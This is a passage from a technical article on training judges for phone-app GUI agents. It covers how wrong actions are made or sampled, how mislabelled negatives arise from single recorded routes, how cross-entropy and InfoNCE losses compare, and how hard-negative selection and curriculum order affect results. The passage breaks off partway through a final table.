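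| Judge | Accuracy | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 82% | 35% |
| 50,000 negatives identified by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 92% | 19% |
| 50,000 rule-made negatives | 60.0% | 91% | 30% |
| Full set | 63.1% | 92% | 34% |
| Full set, then reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 86% | 50% |

Fine-tuning on the rule-made negatives made the judge more lenient rather than too strict, so it accepted more right actions and more wrong ones. Tripling the data barely changed how many wrong actions it caught compared with the untrained model. The judge beat the untrained model at both accepting right actions and catching wrong ones only after reinforcement learning on the same examples, so the negatives were useful, but ordinary fine-tuning did not make good use of them.

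Wu and colleagues blame the poor result of the GPT-4o negatives on noisy labels, and results from their own benchmark support this. GPT-4o judged the 738 test actions with 62.2% accuracy. Its scores imply that it called 252 of them wrong, and that 81 of those, about a third, were right. In an ordinary run, where most steps are right, an even larger share of the actions it called wrong would be right. But a judge trained on right actions labelled as wrong should reject more right actions, and the judge trained on the GPT-4o negatives rejected fewer. Perhaps the labels were so inconsistent that it learned little about when to reject.

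GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier judge for phone agents, is a weak parallel. Wu and colleagues list it among the projects that used model-identified negatives. On their benchmark it scored 59.5%, only 1.2 points more than the model it was trained from. They attribute this to its small, narrow training set of about 11,000 examples, all from phones.

The results of Wu and Sun are compatible because the two comparisons changed different things. Sun and colleagues labelled an action wrong if it differed from the recorded one, whatever its source, so the labels were of broadly similar quality and the errors differed mainly in variety. Wu and colleagues changed how actions were labelled. Their rules created errors through known alterations, while GPT-4o judged whether actions were wrong and was often mistaken. An agent's real mistakes can therefore be the better material and still make a worse training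 set if the labels are poor.

Neither study compared errors made by rules with errors sampled from agents when the labels for both were equally reliable. Until a study does, it makes sense to sample mistakes from agents where people or the environment can check them, and to use rules to produce errors that the samples rarely contain.

### When the judge learns to detect the edit

A model learns a shortcut when it gets the training examples right by using a clue unrelated to the task. Manufactured negatives can contain many such clues. In Song and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote the instructions for the manufactured negatives, while the successful demonstrations kept their original instructions. A judge could learn to recognise GPT-5.2's writing and reject any example that contained it. This judge would do well on test examples made the same way. In use, however, users write all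 the instructions, so the clue would be absent and the judge would have no basis for rejecting anything.

The results don't suggest that the judge relied heavily on writing style. If it had, it should have rejected more of the runs with changed instructions after training, but it rejected fewer.

Agrawal and colleagues name such clues as a reason for using later steps from the same solution, since nobody has rewritten them. The final root of the equation is a negative near the beginning and the right step at the end, so its wording alone can't settle the verdict. The same idea can protect other procedures. A clue stops being useful if right actions carry it as often as wrong ones, so the developer makes a harmless version of each edit and applies it to right examples:

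| Procedure | Possible clue | Right examples to add |
|---|---|---|
| Move a tap to another element | The tap lands in the exact centre of a button | Recorded taps moved to the centre of the correct button |
| Repeat a click | Two identical actions in a row | Clicks that the task requires twice, such as "+" for two extra tickets |
| Change the instruction | The writing habits of the model | Original instructions paraphrased by the same model |
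| Edit the agent's message | The phrasing or length of the new text | Good messages reworded by the same model |
| Sample actions from another agent | Where on a button that agent usually taps | Right actions sampled from the same agent |

Length is the easiest clue to measure. Plan-RewardBench divides its pairs into seven groups, and in six of them the better and worse runs differ in average length by about 5% or less. In the group on refusing unsafe requests, the better runs average 1,219 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the worse ones 2,233. A judge trained on those pairs could learn to choose the shorter run. The group has only 51 pairs, but it counts for a seventh of the overall score, which is the average of the seven groups.

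A more general check can detect clues that nobody has thought of. It trains a small classifier on the same labels but hides the information needed for a proper verdict. For changed instructions, the classifier would receive only the text of the instruction. An instruction is right or wrong only in relation to a run, so the classifier should score about 50% on a balanced set. If it scores 80%, the wording helps predict the label. The test is harder to interpret for actions. Pressing Home in the middle of a task is usually wrong, so a classifier that is given only the action can score above chance even if the data has no flaw.

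Harmless edits can also test the finished judge. Suppose it rejects 8% of right actions with their original instructions and 30% when a model has paraphrased those instructions without changing their meaning. This gap would show that the judge reacts to the paraphrasing, and a test using only original recordings would miss the extra false rejections.

A third check compares the judge's performance on manufactured and real mistakes. The OS-Oracle judge trained on 50,000 rule-made negatives rejected only 30% of the wrong actions that an agent had proposed. If it also missed most new rule-made errors, it had learned little, but if it caught nearly all of them, it had probably learned to recognise patterns specific to the rules. Wu and colleagues published only the result on the agent's actions, so either explanation is possible.

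## Checking that an action labelled wrong is wrong

Most training sets for action judges mark an action as wrong if it differs from the one recorded at that step. This does little harm among easy negatives, since pressing Home in the middle of a booking is wrong whichever route the recorded user took. It does more harm among hard negatives because a valid alternative, such as tapping the calendar icon, relates to the task and closely resembles the recorded action. A search for convincing wrong actions will therefore find right ones too.

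### One recorded route

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, state the problem as an implication that holds in only one direction. Let A be the set of all valid actions on a screen, and let the label r be 1 if an action matches the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

r = 1 implies that the action is in A, but r = 0 does not imply that it is outside A.

Wang and colleagues trained GAIA, a judge of phone actions, on labels of this kind. Agents proposed actions for recorded tasks, and a proposal counted as right if it matched the recording. Swipes had to go in the same direction, typed text had to match, and clicks had to land within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded point.

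In one test case, the agent could go back a page by tapping a Back icon or by triggering the phone's own Back action. The two do the same thing, but the benchmark counts only one as right. The first version of the judge did not pick that one. The second version, trained on additional examples with the same kind of label, did, which raised the measured score but made no difference that a user would have noticed.

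A looser matching rule keeps some right actions from being labelled wrong, but it also accepts some wrong actions as right. If seven dates fill the width of the booking page, neighbouring dates are about 14% of the width apart. Under a looser rule, a tap on the right-hand half of Friday could count as a tap on Saturday.

Matching an action against one answer is still common. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) scores agents' steps this way and counts a click as successful only if it lands inside the target element.

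Sun and colleagues apply the rule even more broadly in training their judge, BBCritic. In the first stage, software detects every interactive element on the screen, and all of them except the recorded target become negatives, about 58 per example. The second stage adds the sampled actions as negatives, on the grounds that a departure from the recording would not advance the task. But the team's own benchmark, BBBench, includes 652 actions that advance the task, though less efficiently.

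The recorded action can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% of AndroidControl, a source of training data for both GAIA and BBCritic, has errors in action types or coordinates. If the recorded tap is in the wrong place and an agent proposes a tap in the right place, the matching rule marks the agent's action as wrong.

### How many negatives are valid

In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) collected the valid actions on 4,173 phone screens and found an average of 2.95 per screen. Screens with more elements tended to have more valid actions. They conclude that a dataset with one accepted answer has up to a 66% chance (1 − 1/2.95) of penalising a valid action. This is a worst case because it assumes that agents choose each valid action equally often.

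Their own results suggest a much lower rate. On tasks from AndroidWorld, one agent's success rate was 16.2% when each step had a single accepted answer and 34.0% when steps could have several. Human judges put it at 32.3%. The tasks averaged about nine steps, and a single rejected step fails the whole task. If each valid step had the same independent risk of being rejected, a risk of 8% would be enough to halve the success rate, since 0.92⁹ is about 0.47.

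BBBench has 18,192 candidate actions on 591 screens. Of these, 1,612 advance the task by the most efficient route and 652 by a less efficient one. If a developer accepted only the recorded action on each screen, some of these valid actions would be labelled wrong. The number depends on how many of the efficient candidates match the recording, since some are taps on different parts of the same button. If they all match, 652 valid actions would be mislabelled. If only one per screen matches, 1,673 would be.

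Valid actions would then make up 4% to 10% of all the negatives. None of them would be among the 13,057 unrelated candidates, because an action that advances the task can't be unrelated to it. They would therefore make up 19% to 37% of the negatives that relate to the task. On one screen, where the task is to subscribe to a YouTube channel, there are six valid detours and only four related wrong actions.

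### What mislabelling does to the score

Suppose the calendar icon appears 100 times in the training data for the film app, always with the same inputs and always as a valid action. In 40 cases the recorded user also tapped it, so it is labelled positive. In the other 60 the user tapped the row of dates, so the matching rule labels it negative. As with the two identical-looking cinema apps, a well-fitted judge scores the icon by its share of positives, 0.4, and rejects it at a threshold of 0.5. More data of the same kind won't help, because 0.4 is the correct score for these labels. Unlike with the cinema apps, more information about the app won't help either, because the label depends on which route the recorded user preferred.

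Sun and colleagues tested how well judges withstand bad labels by randomly flipping up to 5% of the training labels. They measured the margin, defined here as the average score of correct candidates minus that of incorrect ones. The margin shrank by 65.4% for a judge trained to classify each action as right or wrong, and by 12.8% for BBCritic, which learns to rank the right action above a set of wrong ones. The classifier also became worse at choosing actions, while BBCritic remained stable.

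Assuming that labels are flipped at random understates the harm that a single recorded route can do. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) describes random noise in which every example with the same true label has the same chance of being flipped. Suppose the film app's training set has 2,000 examples, half of them right actions, and 60 of the labels (3%) are mistaken. If the mistakes are random, about three of them affect the calendar icon, and its score is 0.97. If all 60 affect the calendar icon, its score is 0.4 and the judge rejects it.

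The test data could not have revealed this harm either. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on AndroidControl, which treats the recorded action as the right answer, so a judge is not penalised for rejecting a valid alternative. Because the original labels already contained errors, the experiment shows only the effect of adding more errors.

BBCritic may also be less robust to concentrated errors than to random ones. Its training most strongly lowers the scores of negatives that score close to the right action, and these are likely to include valid alternatives. Sun and colleagues argue that a valid alternative's score need not fall to zero as long as the recorded action ranks first. That ranking is enough to choose the best of several candidates, but a judge that blocks actions below a threshold could still reject the alternative.

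### Accepting several answers

The most direct remedy is to list more than one valid action for each step. Im and colleagues keep a single recorded route and attach such a list to each screen. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro propose candidates, and people remove the invalid ones and add any that are missing. Three annotators then check each step, and the majority decides. Pilot studies had shown that annotators find additional valid actions more easily when they start from a list.

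Annotators have less work if they follow only one route through each task. For the AndroidWorld tasks, they had to navigate 991 pages, compared with an estimated 6,533 to record every valid route. However, the data then lacks the screens along the other routes. For example, the calendar icon gets the right label, but the data doesn't include the calendar it opens, so a judge trained on this data would not learn which date to tap there.

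*SecAgent* (2026) describes a similar check of all 2,574 steps in a benchmark of Chinese phone apps. The correct answers added during the check include choosing a search suggestion instead of pressing the search button, and swiping to a page instead of tapping its tag.

*ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, covers the screens along several routes. Annotators record multiple valid ways of completing each task, and software merges the recordings into a graph of screens linked by the annotators' actions. Merging adds a risk of wrong labels, because the software has to recognise when two screens are equivalent. If it merged the booking pages with Friday and Saturday selected, "Confirm seats" would count as right even with the wrong day selected.

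These are all benchmarks, and training sets are much larger. GAIA's first training set has about 270,000 examples. Listing every valid action for each one would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the screens that supply the hard negatives.

### Human review and replay

People can also judge each proposed action directly, without comparing it with a recording. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, had people label all 52,000 actions in their training set because human labels proved more reliable than GPT-4o's. To save money, they had GPT-4o write the explanations. When their judge chose among an agent's candidate actions, success on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 37.9%, or about six more of its 116 tasks. That gain is for the judge as a whole, so it does not show how much the human labels contributed.

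It takes less work to review a sample from each grade and find out how serious the problem is. If people check 300 randomly chosen hard negatives and find that 30 are valid, the mislabelled share of all hard negatives is probably between 7% and 14%. A single sample from the whole training set could hide the problem, because most of the sample might be easy negatives.

Reviewers need a question that does not favour the recorded route. BBBench's annotators asked first whether an action advances the task, so tapping the calendar icon passes even if that route takes an extra tap. Sun and colleagues chose annotators with at least three months' experience of similar work and had them practise on 50 examples. Three annotators judged each action independently, and the team replayed the action in an emulator only if the annotators disagreed.

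Replaying both actions would settle GAIA's Back case immediately, because they lead to the same screen. Checking the calendar icon takes longer, since someone has to continue until Saturday is selected. "Confirm seats" with Friday selected is even harder to check, because the app moves on to the next page, which looks like progress. Replay shows what an action does but not whether the user wanted it, so the reviewer has to compare the date with the instruction.

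Replaying an action also requires the app to be in the same state as before. *ElderBench* uses recordings for part of its evaluation because account states, changing content and login restrictions make live apps hard to control. Some actions, such as a real payment, are unsuitable for replay. Because Sun and colleagues replay only disputed actions, a mistake that all three annotators make goes unnoticed.

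### Filtering out doubtful negatives

Search researchers ran into this problem earlier, because they also treat unmarked results as wrong. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) used a collection of 8.8 million passages, with only 1.1 marked as relevant to each question on average. When they read top-ranked unmarked passages, about 70% were relevant.

Their remedy uses two models. A fast one ranks the passages, and a slower, more accurate one reads each question together with a passage. A top-ranked passage becomes a hard negative only if the slower model is confident that it is irrelevant. But the slower model learned from unmarked top-ranked passages labelled as negatives, so its own training data contained the errors it is meant to remove.

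Later work disagreed about whether this filtering is worth the computation. *Condenser* (2021) estimates that filtering takes thousands of times as much computation as collecting the hard negatives, and reports that its search model improved without any filtering. It suggests this happened because a better search model finds better hard negatives. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes a method called SimANS that needs less computation. SimANS picks negatives that are moderately similar to the question because they are less likely to be mislabelled.

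Another filter that takes little compute discards any negative whose score is too close to the right action's. Suppose a judge gives the Saturday tap 0.95, the calendar icon 0.90 and "Confirm seats" with Friday selected 0.85. Discarding negatives within 0.07 of the right action removes the calendar icon, which is mislabelled, and keeps "Confirm seats", which is a real mistake. If those two scores were swapped, the filter would keep the mislabelled negative and discard the most useful one.

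More recent filters use a language model to check whether each candidate is really wrong. According to *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual question-answering dataset, Tirskikh and colleagues found that this method removed mislabelled negatives more effectively than score thresholds did.

How well this check would work for actions depends heavily on the model. On the 738 test actions of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o called 46% of the wrong actions wrong, and 22% of the right ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 actions labelled wrong, 100 of which are actually right, and keeps only those that the model calls wrong. The last row instead uses the rates that Shang and colleagues reported for Qwen3.6-27B when it grouped a run's steps by subgoal before judging them.

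| Filter | Real errors kept | Valid actions kept | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 417 | 22 | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with grouped steps | 665 | 12 | 2% |

GPT-4o halves the share of mislabelled actions but discards more than half of the real errors. The newer model does much better on both measures. Both would probably do worse on hard negatives alone, and the errors they discard are likely the subtle ones the judge most needs in training.

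Yang and colleagues filter the recordings instead. Qwen3-VL-8B predicts each recorded action ten times, and they discard the step if fewer than 30% of the predictions match. A second model then checks that the recorded coordinates fall on the intended element. The two checks reduced about 170,000 steps to 81,000. The first check removes many recording errors, but a model can also fail to match the recording because the step is difficult or has several right answers, so a set filtered this way may contain too few of the steps where a judge is most useful.

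### Allowing for errors in the loss

A developer can also keep the doubtful negatives and reduce their influence on training. Yang and colleagues do this when training agents. For each step they sample a group of actions and multiply the penalty on those that don't match the recording by

λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the share of the group that matches, and λ₀ and κ are settings. Suppose both settings are 0.5 and the group has eight actions. If six match, the other two receive 88% of the usual penalty. If only one matches, the other seven receive 56%. The reasoning is that when an agent has settled on the recorded action, its remaining departures are more likely to be real mistakes.

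The same weights could apply to a judge's negatives, but agreement may be low either because the step has several right answers or because it is so difficult that the agent usually gets it wrong. In the second case, the weights would reduce the influence of good hard negatives. Yang and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings.

Another approach corrects for the average rate of mislabelling. If a share ρ of right actions carry the label "wrong", and no wrong actions carry the label "right", a judge that fits the labels gives a score of

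q = p(1 − ρ)

where p is the true probability that the action is right. Dividing the score by 1 − ρ recovers p, but only if every right action has the same chance of being mislabelled. In the film app's training set, 60 of the 1,000 right actions are mislabelled, so ρ is 0.06. The correction raises the calendar icon's score from 0.40 to 0.43, and the judge still rejects it. The rate for the calendar icon itself is 0.6, which would raise its score to 1, but a developer who knew that rate could simply correct the labels.

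## Choosing the loss, the number of wrong actions and their order

Training adjusts a judge to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. Two judges trained on the same wrong actions can turn out differently, because some losses put most of the weight on the hard ones and others weight all the wrong actions more evenly. The number of wrong actions per right one, and the order in which the judge trains on them, can also change the result.

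### How strongly each loss pushes a wrong action

Let s be the judge's score for an action. It can be any number, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts it into a probability that the action is right. Binary cross-entropy gives each action a separate loss, which is −log σ(s) for a right action and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a wrong one.

InfoNCE asks the judge to rank the right action above a set of wrong ones. If s⁺ is the score of the right action and s₁ to s_N are the scores of the wrong ones, the loss is

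L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ)) ]

The fraction is the right action's share of the total. The temperature, τ, controls how much a difference in score changes that share.

The slope of the loss, called its gradient, determines how strongly training pushes each score up or down. Since 1 − σ(s) equals 1 / (1 + e^s), the cross-entropy loss for a wrong action is log(1 + e^s), and its slope is

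e^s / (1 + e^s) = σ(s)

The downward push therefore equals the probability of being right that the judge currently gives the wrong action. For InfoNCE, differentiating the loss by the score of wrong action k gives

P_k / τ, where P_k = e^(s_k/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ))

P_k is that wrong action's share of the total, so the push on it depends on the scores of all the other actions on the screen. The table applies both formulas to invented scores for the film booking.

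| Action | Score | Cross-entropy | InfoNCE, τ = 1 | InfoNCE, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap Saturday (right) | 2 | up 0.12 | up 0.43 | up 0.56 |
| Press Home (easy) | −2 | down 0.12 | down 0.01 | down 0.0005 |
| Open the snack menu (moderate) | 0 | down 0.50 | down 0.08 | down 0.03 |
| "Confirm seats" with Friday selected (hard) | 1.5 | down 0.82 | down 0.34 | down 0.53 |

Cross-entropy and InfoNCE both push harder against wrong actions with higher scores, but the difference is larger with InfoNCE. Cross-entropy pushes "Confirm seats" about 7 times as hard as pressing Home, and InfoNCE at a temperature of 1 pushes it about 33 times as hard. Sun and colleagues, who chose InfoNCE for BBCritic, write that cross-entropy suppresses all negatives equally, which overstates the contrast and is nearly true only of wrong actions that the judge already accepts with confidence. At scores of 4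 and 7, the cross-entropy pushes are 0.98 and 1.00, while InfoNCE still pushes the higher-scoring action 20 times as hard.

The concern makes more sense on a crowded screen, because the pushes add up. Suppose the booking page offers 50 actions as irrelevant as pressing Home. Under cross-entropy, their pushes total 6.0, about seven times the push on "Confirm seats". Under InfoNCE at a temperature of 1, they total 0.34, compared with 0.23 for "Confirm seats", so even with InfoNCE the easy negatives together get a larger push than the hard one. At a temperature of 0.5, the easy negatives total only 0.02, and "Confirm seats" gets 0.52.

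### What a lower temperature does

The ratio between the pushes on two wrong actions is e^(d/τ), where d is the difference between their scores and τ is the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore squares the ratio. For "Confirm seats" and Home, the ratio rises from 33 to about 1,100.

The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the scores. BBCritic uses a temperature of 0.02 with scores that cover a narrow range, from −1 to 1. The judge runs the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, twice. One run encodes the instruction and the screen as a list of numbers, and the other encodes the proposed action and the same screen, with the tap marked by a red circle. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. At a temperature of 0.02, a difference of only 0.07 between the scores of two wrong actions is enough to produce the 33-fold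 ratio.

A low temperature also magnifies labelling errors. Suppose tapping the calendar icon is a right action, but the training set marks it as wrong, and the judge gives it a score of 2.5, above the 2 for tapping Saturday. At a temperature of 1, the push on the icon is 0.48 and the push on "Confirm seats" is 0.18. At 0.1, they are 9.9 and less than 0.001, so training works almost entirely on lowering the score of a right action.

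If a training set marks a valid action as wrong, InfoNCE can push its score down harder than the scores of actions that really are wrong. For example, on a screen where the task is to subscribe to a YouTube channel, BBCritic's scores after division by the temperature were 8.56 for the "Subscribe" button, 7.66 for the channel menu (a valid detour), 7.38 for the button that clears the search box and 5.28 for typing nothing. If the channel menu were marked as wrong, InfoNCE would push its score down 1.3 times as hard as the clear-search button's and 11 times as hard as the score for typing nothing. A developer who knows of a valid alternative should leave it out of the wrong actions for that step and use it as the right action in a separate example.

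### A ranking has no cut-off

InfoNCE depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score on a screen leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine which scores are high enough to accept. On the YouTube screen, even typing nothing has a clearly positive score. Relative scores are enough for picking the best of several candidates, but the judge will still pick one if all of them are wrong. A judge that blocks actions also needs a threshold, which must be set separately.

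Cross-entropy ties each score to a probability, although the proportion of wrong actions in the training set shifts that probability. However, it can keep changing scores that already rank the actions correctly. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a correct mathematical step scored 0.85 and a subtly wrong one scored 0.80. The ranking is right, but cross-entropy still pushes the wrong step's score hard towards 0. Because the two steps share most of their reasoning, this can also lower the correct step's score and cause false rejections.

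The same could happen with "Confirm seats", because the screens with Friday and Saturday selected are almost identical. A judge that has not yet learned to check the date can lower the wrong tap's score only by also lowering the right tap's score. InfoNCE also lowers the wrong tap's score, so it does not remove this risk.

### Tests of the losses and the number of negatives

Sun and colleagues compared the losses by training a small version of BBCritic on the same data with 2, 4, 8 or 16 wrong screen elements per right action. The trained model then chose among an agent's proposals on AndroidControl. The margin is the average score of the correct proposals minus the average score of the incorrect ones.

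| Loss | Wrong actions per right one | Step success | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2 | 54.4% | +0.24 |
| Cross-entropy | 16 | 50.8% | −0.30 |
| InfoNCE | 2 | 65.6% | +0.78 |
| InfoNCE | 16 | 66.4% | +0.96 |

With 16 wrong actions, the cross-entropy judge gave incorrect proposals higher scores than correct ones on average. A surplus of wrong actions can't explain this by itself, because it should lower all scores by roughly the same amount and leave the margin between correct and incorrect proposals unchanged. Easy wrong actions may also have outweighed the hard ones, as on the crowded booking page, but that can hardly explain why the cross-entropy judge was already more than 11 points behind with only two wrong actions. In the main experiments, the agent Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 57.9% of steps without any judge. If the same agent supplied the proposals in this test, using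 the cross-entropy judge was worse than using no judge.

Evidence from search favours cross-entropy instead. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained rerankers, models that score how well a search result answers a query. They also used Qwen2.5-VL and gave each right result four wrong ones. Across 40 test sets, cross-entropy averaged 58.1 and InfoNCE 56.4. Cross-entropy beat InfoNCE at every number of wrong results they tried, and it kept improving as that number rose, with its best score at 16.

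To find out why, Dai and colleagues separated the size and direction of each loss's pushes. Their cross-entropy model raises or lowers the score of the word "yes" relative to "no", while their InfoNCE model adjusts only "yes". The InfoNCE model's average rose to 57.9 with the push sizes of cross-entropy, and to 57.0 with only the direction. So most of the gap came from the sizes, which were larger under cross-entropy. They are also larger in the film example, where the pushes on the three wrong actions total 1.44 under cross-entropy and 0.43 under InfoNCE. At a temperature of 1, the InfoNCE total cannot exceed 1, however many wrong actions there are.

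Another of their experiments suggests that much of the benefit of both losses comes from training less on easy examples once the model has learned them. When Dai and colleagues gave every example the same total push, the average fell to 49.5. A simple rule that stopped training on results the model had already learned brought it back to 56.6, about level with InfoNCE.

The design of the models may explain why the two studies disagree. The rerankers take the query and the result as one input and output "yes" or "no", which suits both cross-entropy and a language model's original training. BBCritic encodes the instruction and the action separately and compares them, which is the usual setting for InfoNCE. Temperature may also matter, since Dai and colleagues' InfoNCE formula has no temperature and BBCritic uses a very low one. Sun and colleagues worked on the more relevant task, but many action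 judges, including OS-Oracle, are built more like the rerankers. However, Banerjee, whose judge also scores each action together with the situation, found InfoNCE better at telling right actions from nearly identical wrong ones, so model design can't fully explain the disagreement.

Agrawal and colleagues trained judges of mathematical steps on 132,000 pairs and measured both false acceptances and false rejections. Their pairwise loss, −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), is InfoNCE with one wrong step and a temperature of 1. With cross-entropy, the judge accepted 67.0% of wrong steps and rejected 6.0% of right ones. With the pairwise loss and easier pairs first, it accepted 47.1% and rejected 12.7%, as given earlier. That is about 28 fewer false acceptances and 57 more false rejections per 1,000 steps.

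Part of that change may have come simply from the judge becoming stricter. Agrawal and colleagues also plotted both kinds of error at many thresholds, and the pairwise judge had a better tradeoff than the model they started from. This suggests that it also learned to separate right steps from wrong ones, but the plot omits the judge trained with cross-entropy.

Having some hard wrong actions seems to matter more than how many there are. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that scores reasoning steps using a contrast with wrong answers. Its results differed by only a few points whether it used one, two or four hard wrong answers. A single one gives the strongest contrast, and adding more brings in easier or noisier answers.

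More examples of the same kind also brought modest gains. When Sun and colleagues trained BBCritic on all of their AndroidControl data instead of a quarter of it, the share of cases in which it ranked the right action first rose from 64.2% to 66.5%. On hard positives, where it should prefer an inefficient right action to a related wrong one, its accuracy rose only from 48.2% to 51.2%, which is still close to guessing.

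### Why the hardest examples alone can fail

Researchers working on face recognition met this problem a decade ago. In *FaceNet* (2015), Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained a model to place photos of the same person close together. Their loss compares a photo's distance to another photo of that person with its distance to a photo of someone else:

max(0, d_same − d_other + α)

Here α is how much farther apart photos of different people should be than photos of the same person. If the model puts every photo in the same place, both distances are 0 and the loss is α. If training uses only the hardest wrong photos, those closer than the right one, the loss is above α, so the model can reduce it by putting every photo in the same place, which makes the model useless.

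To prevent collapse, they selected semi-hard examples, in which the wrong photo is farther away than the right one, but by less than α. The loss on these examples is below α, and mapping every photo to the same point would raise it to α.

An action judge can fail in the same way. Suppose it gives the wrong action, "Confirm seats" with Friday selected, a score of 2 and the right action, tapping Saturday, a score of 1. The pairwise loss is 1.31. If the judge ignores the date and gives both actions the same score, the loss falls to 0.69. Reversing the scores would reduce it further, to 0.31, but the judge would first have to learn that the date matters. An easy pair discourages equal scores. If tapping Saturday scores 3 and pressing Home scores 0, the loss is 0.05, and equal scores would raise it to 0.69.

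Hard negatives can also be too alike. If every hard negative in the booking app has the wrong date, the judge may learn to check only the date. It could then accept opening the snack menu once Saturday is selected. Easy and moderate negatives with the right date prevent this.

The hardest negatives are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Dai and colleagues therefore draw half their negatives at random and the other half from a search model's top 100 results, choosing randomly among those 100 instead of taking the top few. They did not publish a comparison with other proportions.

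A developer can also change the weight of hard examples without discarding any. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, weight each negative in proportion to e^(βs), where s is its similarity to the example it is compared with. With β at 0, all negatives have the same weight, and a higher β shifts weight to the harder ones. If the weights are held fixed while the scores change, the ratio between two pushes becomes e^(d(β + 1/τ)), so in the film example, setting β to 1 changes the ratio as much as halving the temperature does. The method also corrects for mislabelled negatives, but only using their average rate.

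Agrawal and colleagues apply a rule close to semi-hard selection. They discard every pair in which the current judge scores the wrong step above the right one, because they consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. They kept about 12,000 of the original 26,000 pairs and 132,000 of the 220,000 in the larger set.

This makes training more stable, but it also discards the pairs the judge gets most wrong. If the judge scores "Confirm seats" above tapping Saturday, the rule removes the pair that would correct the error. It makes more sense to set such pairs aside, check their labels and return the correctly labelled ones to training once the judge has improved.

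### What broad and hard negatives each add

BBCritic has two training stages. The broad stage uses the other screen elements as wrong actions, and the hard stage adds mistakes sampled from another agent. Sun and colleagues left out each stage in turn.

| Training | Step success, AndroidControl | Margin | Step success, GUI Odyssey | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 66.5% | 0.99 | 62.3% | 1.35 |
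| Without the broad first stage | 64.3% | 0.53 | 61.3% | 0.87 |
| Without the hard second stage | 61.3% | 0.72 | 58.8% | 1.12 |

Training on the sampled mistakes appears to help the judge more in choosing the right action, while training on the broad negatives appears to do more to spread the scores apart. This is plausible because the judge chooses among an agent's proposals, which resemble the sampled mistakes. Training on irrelevant buttons helps the judge identify clearly bad actions, which widens the average gap in scores.

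The experiment is weaker evidence about the difficulty grades than the table makes it appear. The second stage keeps the screen elements from the first, so the judge that skipped the first stage was still trained on easy negatives. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a warm-up on broad negatives, not the effect of removing them. The full version also had more training, with one pass through the first stage's data and two through the second's.

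The figures also conflict with the density test, where InfoNCE reached 66.4% with first-stage data alone. The table gives 61.3% without the second stage. The two experiments may have used different agents or amounts of data. If not, the second stage has almost no benefit, because a judge limited to 16 broad negatives did almost as well as one trained on both stages.

The two stages also cannot isolate the effects of the three grades, because moderate negatives occur in both. The screen elements in one stage include related buttons, such as the snack menu, and the agent's mistakes in the other vary in subtlety. A proper test would remove one grade at a time, replace it with the same number of negatives from the other two, and keep the amount of training fixed.

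### The mix and the order

An experiment with chatbots comes closer to separating the grades. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers. For an easy pair, a language model was told to write one good answer and one bad one. A moderate pair combined one of these with an ordinary answer. A hard pair had two ordinary answers, and another model decided which was better. A quarter of the training data was easy, half moderate and a quarter hard.

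They then used each reward model to train a chatbot and counted how often GPT-4o preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original chatbot's. The table gives averages over three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and summarising.

| Training data and order | Gemma-1-2B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, then moderate, then hard | 91% | 93% |
| Gradual shift from easy to hard, no moderate pairs | 86% | 88% |
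| All three grades, stages in random order | 84% | 86% |
| Hard, then moderate, then easy | 79% | 81% |
| Hard pairs only | 83% | 88% |
| Easy pairs only | 82% | 85% |

Moderate pairs seem to help, since both models scored about 5 points lower without them, although the schedule changed too. Training in the reversed order did worse than training on easy or hard pairs alone. One explanation is that the reward model lost the ability to make fine distinctions while training on obvious ones in the last stage. The benefit of going from easy to hard may therefore come as much from finishing with hard pairs as from starting with easy ones.

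The table omits the usual alternative, which is to shuffle pairs of all grades together. Agrawal and colleagues compared ordered and unordered training on the same 12,000 pairs of mathematical steps. Ordering made hardly any difference, changing false acceptances from 61.1% to 60.6% and false rejections from 7.1% to 7.2%. Their judge was already trained when the experiment began, so starting with easy pairs may have done little to help it.

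Other evidence on order is also mixed. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that starting with easy examples helped in some studies of other kinds of model but had little or no benefit in others, and that results for training language models on preferences are similarly mixed. The paper's own results favour starting with easy examples when the measure of difficulty is reliable.

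The case for mixing grades is stronger. Lin and colleagues also tested three other ways of ordering pairs, each with three models on the same three tasks. Replacing a set of hard pairs with a set of the same size that mixed all three grades improved the result in 26 of the 27 comparisons and left one unchanged. The average gain was about 2.5 points. But the easier pairs also had more reliable labels, so cleaner data may account for some of the gain. The study measured the quality of the resulting chatbot, which does not show whether the reward model rejected more good answers.

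The results that Agrawal and colleagues give for each stage do show this. They divided the pairs by the gap between the judge's scores for the right and wrong steps, and trained on the widest gaps first:

| After training on pairs with a gap of | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
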